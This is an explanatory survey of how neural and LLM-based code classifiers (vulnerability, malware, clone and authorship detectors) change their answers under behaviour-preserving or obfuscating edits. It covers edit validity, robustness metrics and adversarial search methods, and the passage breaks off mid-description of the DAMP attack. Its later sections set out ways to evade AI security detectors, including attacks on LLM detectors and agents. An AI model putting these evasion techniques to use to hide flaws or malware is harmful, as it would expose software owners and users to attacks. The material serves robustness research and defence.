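# Sensitivity of neural code classifiers to redundant or obfuscated code: robustness failures and defences

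## What does a neural code classifier read, and what should it ignore?

A neural code classifier is a neural network that takes a program, or part of one, and assigns it a label such as "vulnerable" or "benign". Security analysts use these models to look for flaws in source code and separate malicious files from harmless ones. Software engineers use them to find duplicated code, and forensic analysts use them to work out who wrote a program. A classifier that gives a security verdict is called a detector.

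A neural code classifier can give different answers for programs that behave identically but are written differently. Renaming a variable or adding a line that does nothing can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A change to a program's text or instructions that doesn't alter its observable behaviour is a behaviour-preserving edit (many papers say "semantics-preserving transformation"). Sensitivity to such edits makes a classifier unreliable even when nobody intends harm, and it becomes a security problem when someone has a reason to search for edits that cause wrong answers.

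### Four tasks and their labels

Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether code contains a security flaw. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on the task from leading security and software-engineering venues and found that 88% treat it as a yes-or-no question about a single function. The model typically outputs an estimated probability of a flaw, which a threshold turns into a label.

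Malware detection usually starts from a whole file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files with several kinds of label: malicious or benign, the malware family, behaviours such as "ransomware", and the packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts an executable. The labels come from antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as benign if none does on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. So the label treated as correct in this field is often the later consensus of other detectors.

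Clone detection classifies two pieces of source code as clones or not clones. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard four types of clone. Type-1 clones differ only in comments and layout. Type-2 clones also differ in names, types or literal values, and Type-3 clones also have some statements added, removed or modified. Type-4 clones look different but do the same job. Binary code similarity detection makes a similar comparison between compiled programs whose source is missing.

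Authorship attribution picks the author of a piece of code from a known set of programmers. The related task of authorship verification checks whether a particular person wrote the code, as Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026) explain in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*.

### One function, written four ways

Take a short C function that copies `n` bytes into a 16-byte buffer and adds up the contents:

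```c
int sum_header(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    int total = 0;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        total += buf[i];
    return total;
}
```

The function never compares `n` with 16, so if `n` is 20, `memcpy` writes four bytes past the end of `buf`, which is a buffer overflow. The function alone doesn't show whether an attacker can make `n` equal 20, because every caller might check the length first. Risse and colleagues examined 151 genuinely vulnerable functions from three popular datasets, and in every case they needed information from outside the function to confirm the flaw. If some caller here passes a length straight from the network, the correct label is "vulnerable".

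Here is the function with one variable renamed:

```c
int sum_header(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char packet[16] = {0};
    int total = 0;
    memcpy(packet, src, n);
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        total += packet[i];
    return total;
}
```

With an unused declaration added, the original begins like this and continues as before:

```c
int sum_header(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
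    int total = 0;
    int spare;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

And with its two independent declarations swapped:

```c
int sum_header(const char *src, size_t n) {
    int total = 0;
    char buf[16] = {0};
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

The swap is harmless because neither declaration uses anything that the other sets. For every `n` up to 16, the four versions return the same total. Above 16, the behaviour is undefined in C, and moving a declaration may change which neighbouring bytes the overflow hits. All four versions lack the same check, which is what matters for a vulnerability label.

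### Tokens, graphs and bytes

Many source-code models take a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as `memcpy`, `buf` or a bracket. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. The software splits the function into tokens and turns each into numbers that also encode its position. A transformer, a network that combines information from across the sequence, computes a summary, and a last layer converts the summary into a probability. The input directly includes names, statement order and any comments that haven't been removed. Structure is only implicit, because nothing in the sequence marks the `n` in the third line of the body as the same `n` that appears in the function's header.

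*AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a systematic review, found that tree and graph inputs were more common in the literature than token sequences. However, nine of the top ten models on the leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a public benchmark for code models, took tokens as input when Risse and Böhme chose models for their study. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that small token encoders, with roughly 125 million parameters, remain the practical choice for clone detection and code classification because they need little compute to run.

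A graph makes some relations explicit and drops others. Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026), in *Representation Matters*, compare the common kinds:

- An abstract syntax tree records how expressions nest inside statements and statements inside blocks, but not the order of execution or the movement of data.
- A control-flow graph records which statement can run after which. It does not show how values travel between them.
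- A program dependence graph links a statement to the statements whose values it uses and to the conditions that decide whether it runs. In `sum_header` it would join the parameter `n` to the `memcpy` call.

Designers often merge control and data dependencies into one graph, as *Devign* (2019), an early graph neural network for vulnerability detection, did. Some later graph detectors also replace programmer-chosen names with placeholders such as VAR1 and FUN1, as Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) note in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*. Placeholders remove the differences caused by renaming, but an unused declaration still adds a node to the graph. Das and colleagues list unused declarations among the features that can mislead graph models.

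The choice of input can greatly affect accuracy. Stoltman and colleagues asked a large language model about 107 C and C++ functions. It answered 53.5% correctly from raw source and 83.2% from a syntax tree combined with a dependence graph. The set was nearly balanced, so the raw-source figure is close to guessing. However, more than half the cases were integer overflows, and the experiment did not test stability under edits.

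Malware detectors often have no access to source code. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, fed a network called MalConv the raw bytes of Windows programs, up to about two million per file. A byte may belong to an instruction, text or an image, and only its context shows which. The file's contents can be in almost any order because pointers in the header locate them. MalConv therefore uses each learned pattern's strongest response anywhere in the file, so the pattern's location matters little. More recent designs use transformers. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, reached 98.35% accuracy using only the first 50,000 bytes of each file and ignoring the rest, and longer inputs helped only slightly.

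Machine instructions sit between bytes and source code, and a disassembler recovers them from the file. Variable names are usually gone by this stage. *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code* (2026) describes two ways to present the instructions. A sequence is simple but loses nearly all the control flow. A graph of basic blocks, the straight-line stretches between jumps, keeps most of the control flow but misses jumps whose targets the program computes as it runs.

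The same three edits therefore reach the model in quite different forms:

| Input | Variable renamed | Unused declaration added | Declarations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | Tokens change wherever the name occurs | New tokens appear and later ones shift | Token order changes |
| Syntax tree | Labels change, shape doesn't | New branch | Sibling order changes |
| Control-flow graph | Labels change, edges don't | New statement on the path | Two statements trade places |
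| Dependence graph | Labels change, edges don't | New node that feeds no other statement | No change |
| Compiled code without debugging names | No change | Usually none after optimisation | Possibly a different memory layout |

### The invariance requirement

Write *x* for a program, *t* for a behaviour-preserving edit and *f* for the classifier. The requirement is

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every program and every edit of the kinds in question. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, state it for any task that depends only on what the code does. Their example is even smaller than `sum_header`: a bug detector shouldn't change its answer when `x=2; y=4` becomes `y=4; x=2`. In clone detection the input is a pair, and an edit to one member should leave the verdict on the pair alone. The equation concerns labels, so a score may slide from 0.9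 to 0.6 without breaking it if the threshold is 0.5.

A classifier that labels all code "vulnerable" meets this expectation perfectly, so Risse and Böhme add a second one. They imagine an oracle that returns the true label of any piece of code. The model should keep predicting the correct label after an edit that leaves the oracle's label unchanged, and its prediction should flip when an edit flips the oracle's label, as a security patch does. In `sum_header`, a patch could add one line that rejects any `n` above 16. That patch should change the model's prediction, but the renaming should not, even though it touches three lines.

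A label-irrelevant feature is any property of a program that an edit can change without changing the correct label. In the overflow example, these include the word `buf`, the presence of `spare` and the order of the declarations. Such features are also called "spurious" or "unrelated" in the literature.

### Why training doesn't deliver it

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error on a set of labelled programs. A feature that correlates with the label in that set reduces the error, whatever the reason for the correlation. If most of the overflows in the training data came from one project whose developers liked the name `buf`, giving weight to that name would reduce the error. The version with `packet` isn't in the data, so misclassifying it would not increase the training error.

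Risse and colleagues trained a simple non-neural classifier on nothing but the number of times each word occurs in a function. On the BigVul dataset it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.86, against 0.96 for the state of the art. On Devign's dataset its accuracy was 63%, against 68%. It did much worse on a third dataset, DiverseVul, where its F1 score was 0.11, against 0.48. The experiment shows that a model can score well on two popular benchmarks without access to program structure, though it doesn't prove that neural detectors count words. A word-count classifier also passes the swapped-declarations test every time, because swapping changes no count, so stability under one edit is poor evidence that a model has found the flaw.

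Malware datasets can mislead classifiers in similar ways. Raff and colleagues report that when the benign examples came mostly from a clean Windows installation, models learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". On files whose bytes look almost random, which are often packed or encrypted, Eljamal and Hendawi's detector missed only 0.08% of malware but raised false alarms on 14.24% of harmless programs, compared with 1.94% overall. We would expect this pattern if the model treats packing as evidence of malware. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) classes this kind of reliance on superficial tokens as shortcut learning, and stresses that biased data are enough to produce it, even when no one has tampered with them.

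He and colleagues say that pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled code, encourages sensitivity to surface tokens. A common pretraining task hides about 15% of the tokens and rewards the model for restoring them. If the hidden token is `buf`, only `buf` counts as correct, although the code would run just as well with `packet`. As early as 2020, Yefet, Alon and Yahav found in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that models often relied more on variable names than on program structure. Large pretraining sets do contain many equivalent programs, which helps, but Pei and colleagues point out that exposure to them does not guarantee that a model will treat them alike.

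### When names are evidence

A variable's name is no evidence of a buffer overflow, but names and layout can help identify who wrote the code. Horváth and colleagues list naming conventions, code layout and preferred control structures among the habits that identify a programmer. Renaming `buf` doesn't change who wrote `sum_header`, so strictly the correct label is still the original author. But an attribution model that ignored every name would discard legitimate evidence, and nobody should expect its predictions to stay the same after a thorough rewrite.

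The edits a classifier should ignore depend on its task. If identifiers are renamed in one of two matching fragments, a tool that looks only for Type-1 clones should change its answer, since the texts no longer match, but a detector of Type-4 clones should not. A malware detector should give the same verdict whether or not a program is packed, while a model trained on the packer labels in EMBER2024 has to recognise the packing.

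### Ordinary variation and deliberate manipulation

Most differences between equivalent programs have innocent causes. He and colleagues treat renaming as natural variation, citing style guides, abbreviations and non-English identifiers. Compiled code from the same source also varies with processor architecture, optimisation level and compiler toolchain, as Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Fool Me If You Can*. For such differences, the practical question is how often a classifier misclassifies the variants that people and tools actually produce.

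A classifier that handles nearly all everyday variation in code correctly could still fail against an adversary, who needs to find only one variant that fools it. Malware authors, plagiarists and programmers who want to stay anonymous all have a motive to look for one. Uhm and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit programs to a similarity model and see its outputs, but cannot see its architecture or retrain it. The attacker may want to make two similar pieces of code look different, for instance to hide known malicious code, or to make two different pieces look alike. Uhm and colleagues consider the second goal harder.

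The form of an edit does not show which situation applies. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, describe two successive versions of Mongoose, a networking library, with identical functions and the same vulnerability. In the later version, a developer had moved some code into a helper function, which put two related calls in separate files. An AI agent, a language model that can run tools and work through a task in steps, found the flaw in the earlier version but missed it in the later one. The developer was presumably tidying up. Zhu and colleagues then collected routine changes like this and applied them on purpose, as a way for software owners to slow down attackers by misleading the AI they use to search code.

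## Which edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and how is that checked?

Researchers who edit programs to test a classifier have to keep those programs working as before, just as the developer who tidied up Mongoose had to. If an edit accidentally breaks a program or removes its flaw, a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

A program's observable behaviour is whatever someone can detect from outside as it runs: the values it returns, its output, its changes to files or shared memory, and whether it stops. Speed and memory use usually don't count. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, define obfuscation in these terms, as a change that makes a program harder to understand or analyse while its observable behaviour stays the same. They sort 19 techniques into three classes:

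| Class | What changes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Names | Replace meaningful names with meaningless ones |
| | Comments | Delete them |
| | Formatting | Remove spaces, indentation or braces |
| | Constructs within one language | Turn `for` into `while`, `if` chains into `switch`, loops into recursion |
| | Mix of languages | Insert assembly code; call code written in another language |
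| Data flow | Encoding | Rewrite arithmetic, Boolean or string constants |
| | Structure | Combine variables, split them, reorder them, change their scope |
| | Access | Replace fixed access to data with access worked out at run time |
| Control flow | Extra paths | Add conditions with a fixed but obscure outcome |
| | Order of blocks | Flatten the control flow |
| | Execution itself | Virtualise the code |

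Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 edits meant to preserve behaviour in 28 publications. Renaming variables was by far the most common, appearing in 25 of the publications. Twelve added dead code, meaning code that never runs or runs without affecting the result, and five reordered statements. Almost all of these edits preserve behaviour only under certain conditions.

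### Comments, layout and names

A C compiler discards comments before it analyses the code, so adding or deleting one is safe as long as the edit doesn't comment out any code. Extra spaces and line breaks between tokens are almost as safe, though line breaks can change the output of a program that prints its own line numbers. Removing braces is safe only when they enclose a single statement. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a block, so a tool can't simply strip it.

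A renaming has to change every use of one variable and no use of any other, and the new name must not already mean something in the same scope. The renaming tool in Rabin and Alipour (2020), *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, picks a numbered name that doesn't yet exist in the scope. Changing `buf` to `packet` in `sum_header` meets these conditions. Changing `total` to `i` does not:

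```c
int sum_header(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[16] = {0};
    int i = 0;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        i += buf[i];
    return i;
}
```

This version compiles, but it contains an error known as capture. Inside the loop, `i` now refers to the loop counter, so the loop adds the bytes to its own counter. The last line returns the outer `i`, which is still 0.

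Names can also matter outside the function. Renaming `sum_header` itself means updating its callers in every other file. Programs in Java, Python and JavaScript can use reflection to look up a function while they run, using its name stored as text. The lookup fails if a tool renames the function but not the text. C code can contain inline assembly, machine instructions written directly into the source, which may refer to C variables. Hort and colleagues found that one published renaming tool didn't account for this.

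### Dead code

Inserted code that runs must not write to anything the rest of the program reads, produce output, raise an error or run forever. The unused declaration `int spare;` meets these conditions. Repeating the assignment `total = 0` is also safe, but repeating `total += buf[i]` would count each byte twice. Five of the publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed add print statements, which change the program's output if they run. This edit therefore does not strictly preserve behaviour, although it would rarely affect a vulnerability label.

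Almost any code that compiles can be added to a program without changing its behaviour, provided the condition guarding that code is false on every run. The condition can be an opaque predicate, meaning one whose outcome is fixed but hard for a reader or an analysis tool to work out. Whoever writes one must be sure of its outcome for every possible input, including inputs that make integers overflow.

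Rabin and Alipour also wrap Java code in try-catch blocks, which intercept errors. They acknowledge that this changes how the program handles errors, though not how it runs normally. That may be harmless when the task is to guess a method's name, as in their study, but it would be riskier for a detector that looks for badly handled errors.

### Reordering statements

Write R(a) for the set of memory locations that a statement *a* reads, and W(a) for the set it writes. Two neighbouring statements *a* and *b* can trade places if

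W(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅, W(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅ and R(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅,

and if neither can exit the function or program, or do input or output. In words, neither may write anything that the other reads or writes. For three parts of `sum_header` the sets are:

| Code | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `int total = 0;` | Nothing | `total` |
| `memcpy(buf, src, n);` | `src`, `n` and the bytes at `src` | `buf` |
| The `for` loop | `buf`, `total` | `total` |

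The declaration of `total` and the `memcpy` call share no variables, so swapping them leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Swapping the `memcpy` call with the loop changes it, because the call writes `buf` and the loop reads it. The swapped version would still compile, but it would add up sixteen zeros before copying anything and always return 0.

The rule about exits is also necessary. Suppose a developer fixes the overflow by adding `if (n > 16) return -1;` just before the copy. This check reads `n` and writes nothing, so swapping it with `memcpy` meets all three set conditions, but the swap would bring the overflow back because the function would use a bad length before rejecting it.

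### Equivalent control flow and re-encoded constants

The loop in `sum_header` can become a `while` loop:

```c
    int i = 0;
    while (i < 16) {
        total += buf[i];
        i++;
    }
```

Replacing the `for` loop with this `while` loop is safe here because the loop contains no `continue` statement and nothing else in the function uses the name `i`. A `continue` statement jumps to the increment in a `for` loop but would skip it in this `while` loop, which might then never end.

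Related edits have similar traps:

- A chain of `if` statements can become a C `switch` only if every test compares the same integer with a different constant.
- Going the other way, a tool has to handle cases that deliberately run on into the next one.
- Recursion may need extra memory for every step, so it could replace a loop of 16 steps but might crash on a loop of a million.
- Moving a declaration into a loop is safe only if no later code needs the variable. Hort and colleagues describe a published edit that moved a definition of `i` into one loop even though a second loop also used it.

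An edit that replaces a constant with another expression must keep the same value and a suitable type, and the language must allow the new expression in that position. For example, the size of `buf` can be written as `4 * 4` instead of `16`, but not as an ordinary variable, because C doesn't allow the initialiser `{0}` on an array whose size is known only at run time.

Changes to data structures can affect code elsewhere. Reordering the fields of a record breaks a program that writes the record to a file byte by byte and expects the old order when reading it back. If `total` became a global variable, two threads calling `sum_header` at once would both add to it.

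A tiny edit can also introduce a bug. Changing `i < 16` to `i <= 16` in `sum_header` adds one character and makes the loop read past the end of the buffer. *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about changes to code, includes edits that preserve behaviour, such as renaming and dead code, and edits that swap one arithmetic, logical or comparison operator for another. Software testers use such swaps to inject bugs.

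### Flattening and virtualisation

Control-flow flattening cuts a function into blocks, puts them all inside one loop, and adds a variable that determines which block runs next. In `sum_header`, the blocks might be the copy, the loop test, the addition and the return, and they could appear in any order in the source code. The edit is safe if each block always sets the variable to the correct next block and variables shared between blocks keep their values from one pass through the loop to the next.

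Virtualisation goes further by translating the function into instructions for an invented machine and adding an interpreter that runs them. A reader sees a general-purpose loop and a table of numbers, and would have to decode the numbers to notice the missing length check. The translator and interpreter must together reproduce every operation exactly, including integer sizes and calls to outside functions.

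Li and colleagues used gpt-4o, a general-purpose language model, to carry out all 19 techniques in four programming languages, which avoided writing a separate tool for each language. However, a model can make the right kind of edit and still get a detail wrong, so the edited programs need checking.

### Why there is no universal check

Suppose a tool could take any two programs and always determine correctly whether they behave the same. Choose any program *P* and an input for it, and write two functions:

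- *A* returns 0 at once.
- *B* runs *P* on that input, discards any output, and then returns 0.

*A* and *B* behave the same exactly when *P* eventually stops, so the tool could determine whether any program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it for all programs, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. So no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs.

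Proofs for particular edits are still possible. For example, once someone has proved that renaming a local variable to an unused name is safe, a tool only has to check that the proof's conditions hold. Hort and colleagues suggest a shared collection of edits with proofs of correctness. Zhu and colleagues also set safe-by-construction edits as a goal for future work. For now, most researchers rely on checks that can expose an unsafe edit but can't prove that an edit is safe.

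### The practical checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Malformed code | `buf` renamed in one place but not in others |
| Compiling | Undeclared names, many type errors | `total` renamed to `i` |
| Project tests | Wrong results on inputs the developers chose | Errors in code that no test runs |
| Fuzzing with output comparison | Wrong results on many generated inputs | Differences on inputs the fuzzer never produced |
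| Replaying an input that triggers the bug | Loss of the known flaw | Changes that don't affect that input |

Parsing is often the only check available for a whole dataset, since many datasets contain isolated functions without the headers and type definitions needed to compile them. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) accepted an edit at the parsing stage if it introduced no new syntax errors. More than 99% of their edited functions passed.

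Sun and colleagues then compiled edited versions of 1,434 functions that could compile alone once standard headers were added. Every function still compiled after they inserted comments, preprocessor directives or dead branches, but 131 failed after renaming because of clashes with names from the headers. Compiling doesn't run the code, and they don't claim that the edited functions behave the same at run time.

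Checking an edit by running the code requires a complete project. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each edited project and ran its own tests. They also spent 48 hours fuzzing the original programs, automatically running them on large numbers of generated inputs. They recorded the outputs, ran the edited versions on the same inputs, and kept only edits that left the outputs unchanged. Finally, they replayed the input known to trigger the vulnerability. If a check failed, the AI agent making the edits received the errors and tried again.

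Even this process has gaps. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 63 edits in three projects by hand and judged 58 equivalent to the original. The other five changed how the program handled null pointers, which point to nothing. In c-blosc2, a compression library, a missing compressor name crashed the original code, but the edited code chose a default compressor. Zhu and colleagues accepted the five edits because the inputs that triggered the bugs they were studying were never empty. That is reasonable for an experiment about one known bug per project. But a crash on a null pointer is itself a bug, so if a detector examines only the affected function, a different answer after the edit might be correct.

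### Same behaviour, same label?

Unlike the other checks, replaying the trigger tests whether the flaw is still there. An edit can preserve a program's behaviour but change its label, or the reverse.

Adding the local variable `spare` to `sum_header` can change what the function does when `n` is 20. While a function runs, its local variables usually occupy an area of memory called a stack frame, which the compiler lays out. The four extra bytes might overwrite `total`, unused padding, or data the program needs to return to its caller. Another variable can shift this layout, so the same 20-byte input might produce a wrong sum in one version and a crash in the other. An optimising compiler would usually remove `spare`, though, because it does nothing.

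The edit still preserves all the behaviour that C defines, and the label should stay "vulnerable" because the length check is still missing. The layout could matter if the label were "an attacker can take control of the program".

The legal swap of `total` and `memcpy` has a similar effect. In the original order, an overflow that reaches `total` corrupts the sum. In the swapped order, the function sets `total` to 0 after the copy, which overwrites the corrupted value. A replay that checks only for a crash or a wrong result could therefore miss a flaw that is still present. A sanitizer, a tool that adds checks for invalid memory accesses, can report the out-of-bounds write itself.

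The patch that rejects any `n` above 16 causes the opposite problem. It changes the label, even though it affects only values above 16, where the unpatched function has no defined behaviour to preserve. Both versions give the same results in tests with ordinary inputs.

This can happen by accident. The routine changes that Zhu and colleagues collected include adding a check before memory operations and replacing a fixed-size buffer with a container that can grow. Either could remove the overflow from `sum_header`, so replaying the trigger is necessary even after every other test has passed.

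Risse and Böhme avoid part of the problem by defining a "semantic preserving" edit as one that leaves the true vulnerability label unchanged, even if it changes the program's behaviour. Under this definition, `return total + 1` could replace `return total`, even though every caller would get the wrong sum. This edit is acceptable for testing a vulnerability detector, but it would be a poor test for a clone detector because the two functions no longer return the same result.

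### How invalid edits distort results

Hort and colleagues implemented 39 edits from four earlier publications, including Risse and Böhme's, and applied them to C and C++ functions from Devign's dataset. They checked up to 20 edited functions for each edit by hand and rejected 23 of the 39 edits because they found at least one change in meaning.

One bad case was enough to reject an edit, so most of the edited programs in earlier studies may still have been correct. Some of the edits were designed for other tasks or for whole files, and failed on isolated functions. An edit that changes a program's meaning may also preserve its vulnerability label. Even so, the result is a good reason not to trust an edit just because its creators call it "semantic-preserving".

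Invalid edits can inflate the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a detector correctly flags 100 vulnerable functions, and an edit accidentally removes the flaw from 10 of them. The detector now correctly labels those 10 "benign" and mislabels 18 of the other 90. A researcher who assumes the edit preserved behaviour would count all 28 changed labels as errors and report a rate of 28%. The true rate among valid edits is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

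The reported rate can also be too low. If the edit instead leaves 10 functions unable to compile and the detector still flags them, the reported rate would be 18%, because the 10 broken programs count as successes for the detector. Sun and colleagues knowingly accept this underestimate by counting renamed functions that don't compile as failed attacks. In their set of 1,434 functions, the measured success rate for renaming therefore could not exceed 90.9%, even if every valid renaming fooled the detector.

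## How is sensitivity measured, with random edits and with an adversary's search?

Even when every edit is valid, the measured effect depends on what researchers count, so the same experiment can correctly give a rate of 10% or 43%. The effect also depends on whether they apply one random edit to each program or run a search that tries edits until the classifier makes a mistake.

### Counting the changed answers

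Suppose a detector examines 100 vulnerable functions and flags 70 of them. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions it detects, is 70%. A researcher then makes three edited copies of every function: one with a renamed variable, one with dead code and one with an extra comment. Among the 70 detected functions, renaming changes 14 answers to "benign", dead code changes 21 and the comment changes 7. These 42 changes come from only 30 distinct functions, because the detector misses some functions in more than one version.

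Suppose also that renaming happens to turn 5 of the 30 missed functions into detections. The usual measures are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (renaming) | Answers that change in either direction, out of all answers | 19/100 = 19% |
| Accuracy drop (renaming) | Accuracy before the edit minus accuracy after it | 70% − 61% = 9 points |
| Conditional attack success rate | Detections that one edit removes, out of the original detections | 14/70 = 20%, 21/70 = 30%, 7/70 = 10% |
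| Union success rate | Detections that at least one edit removes, out of the original detections | 30/70 = 42.9% |
| Complete resistance | Detections that no edit removes, out of the original detections | 40/70 = 57.1% |
| End-to-end recall drop | Detections that at least one edit removes, out of all vulnerable functions | 30/100 = 30 points, from 70% to 40% |

Accuracy can hide changes in a classifier's answers because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. If renaming had turned 14 misses into detections instead of 5, accuracy would have stayed at 70% even though 28 answers changed.

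The attack success rate is "conditional" because it covers only answers that were correct before the attack. If the researcher counted the 30 missed functions as having withstood the attack, the rate for renaming would fall from 20% to 14%, and a detector would look more robust the more flaws it missed.

The union success rate applies when an attacker can try all three edits and keep whichever works. Sun and colleagues introduced complete resistance, which is 100% minus the union rate. Testing a fourth edit could lower complete resistance but never raise it, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both tested the same edits.

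The recall drop is the original recall multiplied by the union rate. Sun and colleagues' results for two open language models show why both figures matter. Llama 3.1 8B lost a larger share of its detections under edits than StarCoder2 15B did (99.7% compared with 87.7%), but its recall fell by less (31 points compared with 87) because it had flagged only 31% of the vulnerable functions before the edits.

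Yefet and colleagues instead report "robustness", the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, so a robustness of 6% means an attack success rate of 94%. They also test targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong answer chosen in advance. With only two labels there is just one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent.

### Benign code, real fixes and repeated runs

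A detector that always answers "vulnerable" would score 100% on complete resistance, so a study has to test benign code as well. Sun and colleagues tested 500 benign functions, and the results change how to read their main findings. CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for vulnerability detection, flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the benign ones, so its warnings carried essentially no information even before anyone edited the code.

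Sun and colleagues also applied their edits to the benign functions. In all five models they tested this way, every function the model had correctly labelled benign kept that label. They conclude that the edits cause targeted misses, not general confusion. However, they had optimised the edits to produce the label "benign", so these labels were the least likely to change. It would be more informative to know how many false alarms the same edits removed.

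Benign functions from other files are an incomplete control because a detector could distinguish them from vulnerable functions by their style. A stricter test uses the same function before and after a security fix, drawn from collections of vulnerable and patched pairs. This checks Risse and Böhme's second requirement, that a real fix should change the answer. A detector that labels every function vulnerable fails this test.

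Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on identical code, which also complicates measurement. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced 243 distinct findings. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one. No model in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave consistent results over three identical runs, though Google's Gemini came close.

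*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports results for 26 prompts, each run ten times with several of Anthropic's Claude models. On average, about 81% of the runs on a prompt gave its most common verdict. If a model flags a function in 80% of runs, two runs on the same code will give different verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who ran the original and the edited copy once each could easily mistake this difference for sensitivity to the edit.

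Setting a language model's temperature to 0, so that it always chooses its most probable next token, reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model at temperature 0 to classify 200 "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. A second run with the same prompt changed 11 verdicts (5.5%), which the paper attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and possible changes in how the provider runs the model. Rewording the prompt changed 18 verdicts. Seven skills were in both groups, whereas chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so verdicts on borderline cases seem to change easily, even when the prompt stays the same.

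Noise inflates the union rate most. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of missing the flaw each time it re-examines a function it had flagged. Five edited copies would then produce at least one miss for 23% of functions (1 − 0.95⁵), even if the edits had no effect. The remedy is to run the unedited function once for each edited copy and compare the two rates.

### Average case and worst case

Applying edits at random estimates how often a classifier fails on typical variants of a program. An adversary cares about the worst variant. To state the adversary's problem precisely, write *T(x)* for the set of allowed edits to a program *x*, *y* for its correct label, and *L* for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The adversary looks for the edit that achieves

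max L(f(t(x)), y), over all t in T(x),

where *f* now stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) poses the problem this way, with *T(x)* limited to modifications that keep the label correct. Adversarial training then adjusts the model to make this maximum as small as possible.

A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a detector correctly gives `sum_header` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable, for a loss of 0.11. Renaming `buf` lowers the probability to 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.51, but the label stays the same because the threshold is 0.5. Renaming `total` as well lowers the probability to 0.4, raises the loss to 0.92 and flips the label. A search that tracks the loss can therefore detect progress after the first renaming, before the label changes.

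No search can try every possible edit. The function contains five names that could change (`src`, `n`, `buf`, `total` and `i`), and with 10,000 candidates for each, there are about 10²⁰ combinations, even without adding lines or changing loops. Finding a valid edit that fools the model proves that the model fails on that program, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst case.

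The success rate of an adversary's search is a kind of union rate, because the search succeeds if any of its attempts does. A 50% rate after thousands of attempts per program is therefore not comparable to a 50% rate after one fixed edit.

### What the adversary has access to

In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model's parameters and can calculate how each part of the input affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit programs and read the outputs. Each output may include a confidence score or be just a label, and a label alone gives the search far less guidance.

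In a transfer attack, the adversary optimises an edit on a different model, called a surrogate, and applies the result to the target. Sun and colleagues estimate that searches that query the target often need more than 1,000 queries for each function, while a transferred edit needs just one. However, an edit optimised on the surrogate may work poorly on the target, so a low success rate for transferred edits is weak evidence of robustness.

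A white-box attack can be impractical even for an adversary who has the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, to optimise one type of edit on a 32-billion-parameter model. They therefore treat models of this size as a separate "gray-box" case, in which most adversaries would use transfer attacks instead.

### How search methods developed, 2020 to 2023

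The best-known search methods were developed when code models were much smaller, and their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Early methods required white-box access to the model, while later ones needed only black-box access. Methods after that began to use more natural names and to change the program's structure.

Yefet and colleagues' method from 2020, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), is a white-box attack. Training a network relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. DAMP keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient for the input instead. But a name is not a number that can be nudged up or down. DAMP therefore represents it as a list *v* with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. It then calculates

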